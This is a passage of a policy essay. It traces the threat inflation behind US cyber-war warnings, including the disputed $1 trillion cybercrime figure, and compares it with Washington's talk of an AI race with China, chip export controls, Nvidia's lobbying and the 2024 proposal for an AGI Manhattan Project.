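Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, gave the most famous of the speeches on 11 October 2012, to business executives aboard an aircraft carrier that is now a museum in New York. In the speech, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, Panetta (2012) imagined attackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating city water supplies and shutting down much of the power grid, perhaps during a physical attack. He said the result could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He had already used the phrase many times, including before Congress, as Garamone (2012) notes in *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense*.

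Panetta's main real example was Shamoon, a virus that had wiped more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company that summer. An op-ed republished by Brookings, *Pentagon Chief Reveals 'Classified' Cyber Threats*, pointed out that security researchers had described the virus in August and that the company said its oil production was unaffected. The United States and Israel had made Stuxnet, the most damaging cyberattack then publicly known, which helped destroy about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. This recalls the missile gap, when the United States had been ahead all along. The comparison is limited, because McConnell and Panetta were talking about defence, and a country can be the best at breaking into other people's networks while leaving its own exposed.

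Panetta also asked his audience to help revive the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which had stalled in the Senate.

### The trillion-dollar estimate

Officials usually supported these warnings with a number, most often the claim that cybercrime cost the world $1 trillion a year. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), writing for the investigative newsroom ProPublica, traced the figure to a press release.

In 2008 the security software company McAfee commissioned a report on data theft and put a public relations official in charge of it. A marketing company surveyed about 1,000 technology executives around the world. Researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers and helped to write the report, which found that the executives' companies had each lost intellectual property worth $4.6 million on average in 2008. McAfee released it in January 2009 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The accompanying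 press release said that companies worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion, a figure that did not appear in the report.

McAfee did not explain the method until 2012. Its spokesman said that people had kept asking for a total, so a group of the company's technology, marketing and sales staff built a model. They multiplied the average loss per company by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. At $4.6 million each, a total of $1 trillion requires about 217,000 companies, so each respondent represented more than 200 companies that McAfee had not surveyed. The respondents were also guessing at their losses, because a company often does not know that someone has copied its files, and has no good way to value a stolen design that the thief may never manage to use.

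Surveys of this sort are very sensitive to a few large answers. Slashdot's *The $1 Trillion Cybercrime Myth* repeats an example from Microsoft researchers Dinei Florencio and Cormac Herley. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000 and everyone else lost nothing, the average loss is $50. Across 200 million people, that becomes $10 billion, based entirely on one unverified claim. Random errors also don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

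The Purdue researchers disowned the estimate. One of them, Jackie Rees Ulmer, saw a draft of the press release a few days before its release and raised her concerns with McAfee. The company says nobody told it that the survey could not support the estimate. Ross Anderson of Cambridge, whom the report listed as a contributor, called the estimate's intellectual quality "below abysmal".

By then President Obama had used the figure in his first major speech on cybersecurity, in May 2009, and the policy review published with the speech had cited McAfee's press release in a footnote. Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, said she had trusted the number because it seemed to come from Purdue, and stopped using it after looking into it. In July 2012 General Keith Alexander, who ran both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command, cited it while urging Congress to pass legislation.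 The main sponsors of the 2012 bill had cited it too.

Alexander's other figure had even weaker support. He credited the security company Symantec with an estimate that American companies lost $250 billion a year to the theft of intellectual property. Symantec had taken it from a paper that relied on a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said it had not produced the number, and pointed to a document that cited the US Trade Representative. That office pointed to a paper by the US Chamber of Commerce, which cited the FBI. Nobody could source the figure, but Senator Susan Collins then lent it Alexander's authority by telling the Senate that he believed it.

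McAfee eventually sponsored a better study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which compared cybercrime with more familiar losses such as car crashes and pilferage. CSIS (2013) estimated losses at $100 billion to $500 billion a year worldwide, and about $100 billion for the United States. The Washington Times (2013) reported different ranges from the same research, $300 billion to $400 billion for the world and $24 billion to $120 billion for the United States. The original $1 trillion figure was at least double any of these worldwide estimates. According to BusinessTech's *$1 trillion global hacking cost exaggerated*, when a reporter asked whether McAfee would take the old figure off its website, a vice president replied that this was "a good question" and that he did not know.

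The estimate then climbed back. *CSIS Study Pegs Median Global Cyber-Crime Cost at $445 Billion* (Lemos, 2014) reported that a 2014 study by the same partners put losses in 2013 at $375 billion to $575 billion. The Record's *How Cybercrime Became a $1 Trillion Problem* (2020) gives their figure for 2020 as $945 billion, plus $145 billion that the world spent on cybersecurity, for a total above $1 trillion. This total does not vindicate the 2009 claim, because it describes a world twelve years later with far more ransomware and includes money that customers paid to security companies such as McAfee. It is also set against a figure of $300 billion for 2013, which is below the range published in 2014 and makes the growth look steeper. Lawfare's *New McAfee/CSIS Report on Cybercrime* concluded from the 2014 study only that data in this field were very poor and that people did not even agree on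 what counted as cybercrime.

### Threat inflation

Brito and Watkins took their definition of threat inflation from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. The word "attempt" suggests intent, but people can also inflate a threat unintentionally by repeating a claim from a source they trust. In the case of the trillion-dollar estimate, McAfee had a commercial motive, but Hathaway passed the number on in good faith.

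The definition also assumes that somebody can carry out the disinterested analysis, but few outsiders could because so much of the evidence was classified. Brito and Watkins therefore showed only that the public evidence was thin, not that the danger was small. They accepted that there were real threats and that computer security might well be deplorable. They wanted evidence that people outside government could check, and they gave Stuxnet as a model because researchers had taken the program apart and published what it did.

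Brito and Watkins were most persuasive in explaining how thin evidence came to look solid. Before the Iraq War, officials had talked about "weapons of mass destruction", a phrase that grouped an Iraqi nuclear bomb, which was a remote danger, with chemical weapons, which were a likelier but far smaller one. Talk of cyberattacks likewise grouped blackouts and train crashes with vandalised websites. Officials also often cited the number of times outsiders probed the Pentagon's networks each day, with totals ranging from hundreds of thousands to 360 million. Brito and Watkins compare a probe to trying a doorknob. Automated programs do it constantly, and one cannot tell from the count whether anyone got in.

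Their main target was *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake. It describes an attack that a foreign state could carry out in fifteen minutes, killing several thousand Americans. Most of the book's checkable evidence concerned attacks that had knocked websites offline by flooding them with traffic, as in Estonia in 2007. *Cyber War* also linked two blackouts to malicious software or hackers. Official investigators had found no malicious software behind the first, in North America in 2003, and had blamed the second, in Brazil in 2007, on soot. Clarke and Knake explained the lack of better evidence by suggesting that attackers were saving their best weapons. No failure to find a threat can count against this kind of reasoning, which is much like General Groves's reasoning about the German bomb in 1944.

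Brito and Watkins also thought a "cyber-industrial complex" was forming, like the military-industrial complex Eisenhower had warned about. Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other arms makers had opened cybersecurity divisions as they prepared for cuts to conventional weapons. When the Air Force began looking for a cyber command headquarters in 2008, communities in 18 states competed for it. The city of Bossier, Louisiana, started on a $100 million office complex that included a bomb-resistant "cyber fortress" with a moat. Cyber Command went to Fort Meade in Maryland, next to the NSA, and the state's governor promised more than 21,000 jobs.

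Brito and Watkins worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, and had their own reasons to dislike the regulation that the warnings supported. This does not refute their argument, any more than McConnell's job refuted his. Princeton CITP's reply, *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, agreed that the subject deserved debate but argued that their conclusions were wrong.

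Other critics questioned whether the imagined catastrophes were plausible. Technology Liberation Front's *Cybersecurity Threat Inflation Watch* (2012) summarises the work of Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, who documented how often "cyber-doom" scenarios appeared in policy debates. Lawson compared the scenarios with real blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing. People in those emergencies had mostly improvised and helped one another, so he saw little reason to expect a cyberattack to make society collapse.

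Thomas Rid, then at King's College London, thought that "cyber war" was the wrong name. He used Clausewitz's account of war, in which an act of war is violent, serves as a means to an end and has a political purpose. He argued that no known cyberattack met all three conditions, and that what people called cyber war was sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which are much older than computers. *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary by Tom Johansmeyer for the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes Rid's conclusion that cyber war "has never happened in the past" and was unlikely in the future. Rid's argument depends on his definition, and an attack that cut off a country's electricity would be serious even if it were classed as sabotage. But the definition matters for policy, because McConnell's use of "war" suggested a response by the military and the NSA, whereas most of the incidents he cited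 called for better computer security.

### What the warnings achieved

The warnings did not persuade enough senators to advance the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, even though the president, the Pentagon and the director of the NSA backed it and its supporters could cite the trillion-dollar estimate. The bill would have made it easier for companies and the government to share information about threats, and created voluntary security standards for operators of critical infrastructure. In August 2012 it won 52 votes, eight short of the 60 it needed to go forward. The sponsors tried again in November, after Panetta's October speech, and won 51.

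The US Chamber of Commerce had fought the bill because it expected the voluntary standards to become compulsory. Some companies stood to sell more security, but many others would have had to buy it, and their side won. This fits poorly with the idea of a cyber-industrial complex. In February 2013 Obama acted without Congress and ordered officials to write voluntary standards, which they published a year later.

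Congress passed an information-sharing law in December 2015, as part of a large spending bill. It protected companies from lawsuits when they shared details of attacks with the government, as Panetta had requested, but left out the baseline standards he had also wanted. By then there had been real disasters. Hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea had ransacked Sony Pictures' network in late 2014. In 2015 the government admitted that intruders, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. Those events probably did more to get the law passed than the Pearl Harbor analogy did, though years of warnings had left Congress with a bill ready to use.

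Spending rose whether or not bills passed. Panetta put the Pentagon's cybersecurity spending at more than $3 billion a year. *Cyber Threat or Cyber Threat Inflation* (2017) reports that Obama requested $19 billion across the government for the 2017 financial year, up 35%. That figure can't be compared directly with the $7.2 billion of 2008 because officials counted different things, though spending clearly rose. The reason is less clear. Federal agencies were moving their work online and losing data to intruders, so they would have needed bigger security budgets even without the Pearl Harbor comparisons. Bush's directive, the largest step of the early period, came before Chertoff's speech, and Lockheed and Boeing were already pursuing the market in 2008.

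Investors did well for a while. Intel completed its $7.68 billion purchase of McAfee in 2011. Booz Allen went public nine months after McConnell's article. FireEye, which detected intrusions, went public in September 2013, and its shares rose 80% on the first day. The first exchange-traded fund devoted to cybersecurity, with the ticker HACK, opened in November 2014. The Sony attack became public less than two weeks later, and after that widely reported break-in the fund grew to over $1 billion by the middle of 2015. But demand for security did not guarantee profits. FireEye was trading below its IPO price by early 2016, and that year Intel agreed to sell control of McAfee at a valuation of $4.2 billion.

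### What happened later

Attacks since 2015 have undermined the view that the danger was mostly invented. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments attributed to Russia, spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and cost companies an estimated $10 billion. AFP's *Cybercrime costs to top $1 trillion this year* (2020) describes a surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2021 a ransomware attack led the operator of the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast to shut it for several days. The federal government then imposed compulsory security rules on pipelines, though the Senate had rejected even voluntary rules in 2012.

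One claim that Brito and Watkins had dismissed as speculation turned out to be close to the truth. In 2009 and 2010, anonymous officials and Clarke's book said that Chinese hackers had gained access to American infrastructure so that they could damage it later. In February 2024, American agencies announced that a Chinese state group had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a crisis. The officials of 2009 were right about the direction China was taking, though this does not prove that they had good evidence at the time.

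AI has since made the problem larger. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited only about 1.4% of them, but that share has held steady while the total has grown, so many more vulnerabilities are being exploited.

Even so, the catastrophe that Panetta described has not happened. No cyberattack has killed thousands of people or paralysed the United States. The harm has mostly taken the forms that Rid listed, along with much ordinary crime. Better defences may be part of the reason, since a warning can look false because people acted on it. But the main bill failed, and Panetta complained that few companies had taken even basic precautions, so defences can't be the whole explanation. States capable of such an attack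 have also had good reason to fear American retaliation.

### Lindsay's parallel with AGI

Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and war at Georgia Tech, thinks talk of AGI repeats this pattern. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), he argues that the cyber debate exaggerated catastrophic warfare and neglected espionage, which was duller but far more common. He expects stories about superintelligence to similarly distract governments from the ordinary ways military AI can go wrong. Commanders may trust it too much and end up in long wars, or officers may come to depend on it and lose the habit of thinking for themselves. He also fears a financial crisis if investors lose confidence.

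He also argues that defence contractors can sell weapons by raising the prospect of a Chinese victory, and that AI companies can attract money by promising paradise and use fears of disaster to support safety rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. He adds that the case for AGI rests on contradictory claims, such as that it will bring both order and chaos, and that a speaker can derive any conclusion from them.

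The part about sellers fits the cyber record well. McAfee's estimate spread because it was large and free and because officials needed a number. Predictions of when AGI will arrive or how much it will add to the economy meet the same demand. Conflation has carried over too, since people now use "the AI race" for several different contests. But self-interest explains AI companies' warnings less well than it explains McAfee's. McAfee sold protection from other people's attacks, so more fear was good for its business. An AI company that calls its own product dangerous may impress investors, but it also invites regulation and frightens customers.

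Lindsay asserts that fear of catastrophe draws attention away from everyday harm, but he does not measure this effect, and the cyber case is less clear than he suggests. The EINSTEIN system, which officials justified partly by the danger of terrorism, also monitors for spying and theft, so exaggerated fears may have led the government to fund useful protection. Whether fears about AI have a similar benefit depends on what governments buy. Better testing of models would help against both ordinary and extreme failures, but a rush to build more powerful systems would not.

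The parallel is weakest on evidence. Brito and Watkins complained that outsiders could not inspect the weapons they were supposed to fear. Anyone can inspect a released AI model by using it, and researchers publish tests of what it can do. Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", arguing that computers don't care about anything and so cannot exercise judgement. GPT-6 Astra's results ten months later make that estimate very hard to defend. Johansmeyer's 2025 claim in a RUSI commentary that hyperbole, rather than AI, was the real threat to cybersecurity also looks hard to defend, because a year later AI helped to double the number of known flaws.

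However, testing a model shows only what it can do, not what a foreign government intends to do with one. Claims that China is racing to build AGI first still depend largely on intelligence, translated speeches and inference, much as claims about Chinese hackers did in 2010.

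## The race with China in Washington: from 2017 to the chip export controls

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Americans who believe in an AI race have cited it ever since. Technology companies used the idea of a race to ask for money and to resist regulation. The Biden administration used it to justify export controls, which ban the sale of advanced AI chips to China or require a licence for it. The Trump administration then used it to justify allowing sales of some of those chips.

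### What China announced

Under the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some areas of AI by 2025 and lead overall by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time. Much of the plan concerned research, education and the use of AI in factories, hospitals and courts. It also called for civilian researchers to share technology with the armed forces, which gave American defence officials reasonable grounds for concern.

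In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington audience that the Chinese would catch up with the Americans in AI by 2020, be better than them by 2025, and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He attributed these predictions to the Chinese government. But the government's 2025 goal covered only some areas of AI, and a government's goal is a poor forecast of what it will achieve.

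In March 2018 Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford, published a more careful reading of China's AI plan. He scored China and the United States on hardware, data, research and commercial activity, and gave China 17 points to America's 33. The plan drew partly on the AI strategy that the Obama administration had published in October 2016, which Chinese officials had studied. American officials then treated China's response as the start of the race, which is roughly what one would expect in a security dilemma.

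Contractors and technology companies noticed the plan quickly. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, Booz Allen Hamilton and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A Booz Allen executive had declared in 2010 that America was losing a cyberwar. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had been courting the Chinese government two years earlier, told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

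### Altman's pitch

In 2017 OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory that had begun to realise how much computing power it would need. That year Sam Altman, one of its founders, warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in the New Yorker in April 2026. When officials asked for evidence, Altman reportedly answered, "I've heard things." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he repeated the claim at several meetings and promised proof that never came. It adds that the officials investigated and found no evidence of such a project, and that one of them concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

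The story depends on what officials remembered years later. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. In a blog post about the attack, he called the New Yorker article "incendiary", and NonZero Newsletter reports that he suggested a link between the two. The article covered far more than the 2017 meetings, and *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses its account of how Altman sells OpenAI's work to investors, regulators and world leaders.

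Altman may have believed what he said. If he spoke after July 2017, he could have meant the new Chinese plan, and a sufficiently secret project would have left little evidence. But a published plan to build an AI industry is very different from a crash programme to build AGI, and Altman should have had more than rumours if he was asking for billions of dollars. Kanchwala notes that he stressed national competition to government officials, but caution and international coordination to people worried about safety.

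OpenAI's pitch for billions in government funding failed, and in 2019 the company turned to Microsoft, which invested $1 billion. In this case, officials were able to check OpenAI's claim about a rival, and did so before committing any money. The public learned of the claim nine years after the pitch, when talk of a race with China to AGI was already common in Washington.

### The National Security Commission on AI

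Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, and Schmidt became its chairman. Its 15 members included the head of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business, and senior AI researchers from Microsoft and Google. Others came from universities, government laboratories and In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. The vice-chairman, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defence. The commission did much of its early work in private, until a privacy group sued and a court ruled that it had to open its meetings.

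The commission's members knew the subject unusually well, but many stood to profit if they told Congress that the race required more spending. The commission wanted the Pentagon to buy more commercial AI, and in December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. The four companies were America's main cloud providers and had been pursuing the Pentagon's business before the commission reported. CNBC found that Schmidt and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. None of this shows that the commission's advice was wrong or that anyone broke a rule.

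In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that America was unprepared and that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Its case was mainly about military and economic power, and AGI played little part in it.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, together with Japan and the Netherlands | The US imposed broad controls in October 2022, and both allies followed in 2023 |
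| Subsidise chip factories in the United States | Congress provided $52.7 billion for chips in August 2022 |
| Give researchers access to government-funded computing power | A pilot programme began in January 2024 |
| Raise Pentagon spending on AI about fivefold | The Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024 |
| Raise civilian AI research spending to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Spending never came close |
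| Create a national academy to train digital staff for government | Congress did not create it |

The government adopted the commission's proposals for countering China and helping industry more readily than those for building up its own expertise. Even the proposals it adopted had support for other reasons. Congress had authorised chip subsidies before the commission finished its report, and the chip shortage during the Covid-19 pandemic had closed car factories, which worried members of Congress who had no interest in AI. The commission probably had its most lasting effect through the people it brought together. Schmidt set up a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, later worked on technology in the Biden White House.

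### How the October 2022 controls worked

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export to China any chip that reached two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. The department said it would normally refuse applications. The second threshold mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which must constantly share their results. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for such training, was 4% above the first threshold and exactly at the second.

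Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and American export law does not ordinarily apply to a factory in Taiwan. The department therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American software or machinery. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on both. To stop China from making its own chips instead, the department also restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips.

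Because the thresholds were public, Nvidia could design chips to fall just below them. Within weeks it was selling China the A800, which had the A100's processing power but slower connections to other chips. In October 2023 the department removed the connection threshold, which blocked the A800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the processing power of its best chip at the time, the H100, but more memory and faster access to it. This made the H20 poor for training models but very good for running finished ones, which is called inference.

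### The AGI reasoning

The department said it imposed the controls because China would use the chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. There was some evidence for this. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, had identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records, nearly all designed by American companies.

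But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted to do more than keep chips away from the Chinese army. Schmidt's commission had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. In September 2022, at an event held by Schmidt's successor organisation, Sullivan said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

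Belief in AGI is a strong reason to want the largest possible lead. If AGI is only a few years away and will bring a decisive strategic advantage, delaying China by even a year could settle the contest permanently. Chips are the obvious way to cause a delay, because a leading model needs a huge number of them, very few companies can make them, and officials can count them. Ideas spread through papers and people, and data is easy to copy, so both are harder to restrict. Specialists call the use of chips to steer AI development compute governance, and the Cairo Review treats it as one of the roots of the export controls.

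Transformer also reports that concern about AGI was part of the motive. It cites a WIRED investigation that traced the key work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who both became White House advisers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, had funded CSET and the RAND Corporation and paid for fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder and also supports the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist.

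It is hard to say how much the AGI reasoning influenced the October 2022 controls. They came out weeks before ChatGPT, and much of the public evidence that senior officials were thinking about AGI dates from afterwards. The first Trump administration had already cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips and pressed the Netherlands to withhold the best chipmaking machines, for reasons unrelated to AGI, so some restriction on Chinese chips was likely anyway. The AGI reasoning more plausibly explains why officials targeted data-centre chips and why they kept tightening the rules when Nvidia found ways to comply.

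The export controls went furthest in January 2025, Biden's last week as president, with a rule on AI diffusion that covered the whole world. About 18 allies could buy chips freely, China and other adversaries could buy almost none, and most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule was also the first American one to control model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Carnegie Endowment (2024) had described a debate among a "small group of actors" who had thought deeply about such questions, but now companies with a lot of foreign business joined in. Oracle, whose chief executive had sat on Schmidt's commission, attacked the rule. The AI Now Institute writes that race talk had once helped the whole technology industry but had become a "double-edged sword" for some of it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap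 the rule.

### Withholding chips or selling them

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the best-known case for withholding chips. In a 2024 essay he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. The allies would use the resulting military superiority to put pressure on other countries and offer them a share of AI's economic benefits, until even authoritarian states had reason to join. He has warned that if China builds powerful AI first, it could surpass the United States economically and militarily.

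Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, argue that restricting chip sales to China will lose the United States the race. For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", the combination of chips, software and models that developers build on. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's software, which keeps them buying Nvidia's chips. Huang and Sacks argue that if Chinese developers can't buy those chips, they will learn to use Huawei's, and Huawei will earn the money it needs to catch up and eventually sell to other countries. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* says that other countries are already pushing out American suppliers, partly because export controls have been poorly communicated.

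Both sides talk about winning, but Amodei means building AGI first and Sacks means winning the contest over diffusion. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon AGI will arrive. If AGI is three years away, a strong Chinese chip industry in ten years matters little. If it is decades away, or if no single moment will settle the contest, the controls give up a market and strengthen a competitor for a temporary delay. Sriram Krishnan, another Trump adviser, took the second view in 2025, when he called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Progress over the following year made that judgement look premature.

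Huang's position closely fits Nvidia's financial interests. Even with the controls in force, China accounted for about $17 billion of Nvidia's sales, or 13% of the total, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia also promotes "sovereign AI", its term for countries building their own AI capacity, which would largely mean buying Nvidia's chips. But Huang has been consistent, and someone with no financial stake in Nvidia could make the same argument about Huawei.

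Anthropic sells no chips, so the controls cost it nothing directly. They also weaken its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic. But Amodei has taken positions that cost his company money or risked doing so. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under Chinese ownership. An executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In January 2026, two months after Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

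The two companies had already quarrelled in public. In April 2025 Anthropic argued for strict controls by citing smugglers who had hidden chips in fake pregnant bellies and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales", although customs officers in China and Hong Kong had reported similar cases.

Altman, who once asked for government money to beat China, is less convinced by chip bans than Amodei is. "You can export-control one thing, but maybe not the right thing," he said, as reported in The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating Chinas AI surge*. He thought China might build its own factories or find other ways around the controls.

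### Did the controls slow China?

The evidence supports part of each side's case. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power because of the controls and because they have less money. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have had far fewer chips than American ones. But the founder of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese laboratory, said in 2024 that chip bans were a bigger problem for his company than money, and he had little reason to make American policy look effective.

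Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 discredited the export controls, because DeepSeek had either done without the banned chips or obtained them illegally. But DeepSeek said it used chips that Nvidia had sold legally before the rules tightened, a possibility the argument leaves out. The argument also holds the controls to too high a standard, since they could slow China down without stopping it.

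The drawback of the controls is that they give Chinese policymakers an incentive to push harder for a fully self-reliant chip supply chain (Hass 2026, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*). They had wanted one since at least 2014, when the government set up a large fund for its chip industry. But Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, and the controls forced them to buy from the industry their government was trying to build. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the controls raised costs for Chinese developers, who then became better at making models that needed less computing power.

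### The H20 and the H200

Trump's Commerce Department initially went further than Biden's rules. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with those rules, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. Huang then lobbied Trump personally, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips, and in July the administration agreed to let the sales resume. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the proceeds. Former officials from Trump's first term had protested that the H20 would endanger America's military edge, a concern the payment did not address.

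Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that under the new policy America would sell the Chinese enough chips that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". In China this recalled the opium that British merchants sold there in the nineteenth century under the protection of gunships. According to Phenomenal World, the remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the H20, and the internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips. In October Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

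Lutnick's talk of a race seems to have helped bring about the opposite of what he wanted. He had publicly confirmed that the sales were meant to make China dependent, which made buying the chips harder to defend. Beijing also wanted to create demand for Chinese chips and had raised concerns about the H20's security.

Huang went further on 5 November 2025, telling the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race" and citing its cheaper energy and lighter regulation. Trump had said a few days earlier that Nvidia's most advanced chips would stay out of China. Within hours of Huang's remark, Nvidia published a softer statement from him that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that America had to win by racing ahead and attracting developers everywhere. Both remarks support letting Nvidia sell more chips, though they differ on who is ahead.

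A month later Trump approved sales to China of the H200, in return for 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and is good for training as well as inference. Officials reportedly thought that Huawei could already offer comparable systems, so their view of the competition may have mattered more than Huang's warning. Rules published in January 2026 limited China to half as many of the chips as American customers bought and required independent laboratories to test them before shipment. Chinese authorities held up the first imports. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 sales as a sign that the United States is not racing consistently. A government that was convinced computing power would decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to sell it to its main rival.

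### Rented chips

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them. The controls applied when a chip crossed a border, so a Chinese laboratory could, for example, rent computing time in a Malaysian data centre and train its model over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill against this in January 2026.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted this remote access by requiring companies to get a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule, which came within a year of the administration letting Nvidia sell H200s in China, made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad.

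### Who promoted the race?

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, uses newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings to trace who promoted the idea of an AI race with China between 2017 and 2025. It also compares their arguments with the policies they wanted. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already warned of the dangers of a race narrative in 2018. Hashim edits Transformer, where Liu published an article based largely on the paper.

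They find that technology companies and investors used the race to promote a wide range of policies, including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, told a congressional panel that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper ad that read "America Must Win the AI War". By then people with different commercial ties were gaining influence. Sacks and Krishnan came from venture capital, and Michael Kratsios, the new head of the White House science office, had worked for Scale.

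The paper's central claim is that these people helped to shape American policy as well as commenting on it. The case is convincing on who spoke, who gained and who moved into government. It is weaker on whether policy would have been different without them, which a history of this kind can't easily settle. Liu recognises that some advocates are sincere. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, which he wrote with Heeks, covers a similar subject by reviewing how academic and policy writers justify the comparison with the Cold War and how others can challenge it.

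Invoking China has had mixed results in Washington since 2017, although Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Altman did not get the billions he wanted, and Congress ignored several of the commission's most expensive recommendations. The chip controls went ahead in 2022 even though they hurt Nvidia, a powerful opponent. By 2025 both sides of the argument over chips were promising to beat China, so the promise gave neither side an advantage. Huang's access to the president probably decided the outcome for the H20.

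## The November 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 a commission that advises Congress proposed a crash programme to build AGI before China. Schmidt's commission had wanted more spending on AI in general, but this one named AGI as the goal. The proposal offered little evidence that China had the same goal and hardly any argument for racing. Other writers have argued for and against racing, and they disagree mainly about how long a lead would last and how dangerous it would be to hurry.

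### What the commission proposed

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its members, and its recommendations are not binding. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional called the commission well respected in Washington and wrote that its first recommendation immediately got the attention of every AI policy researcher.

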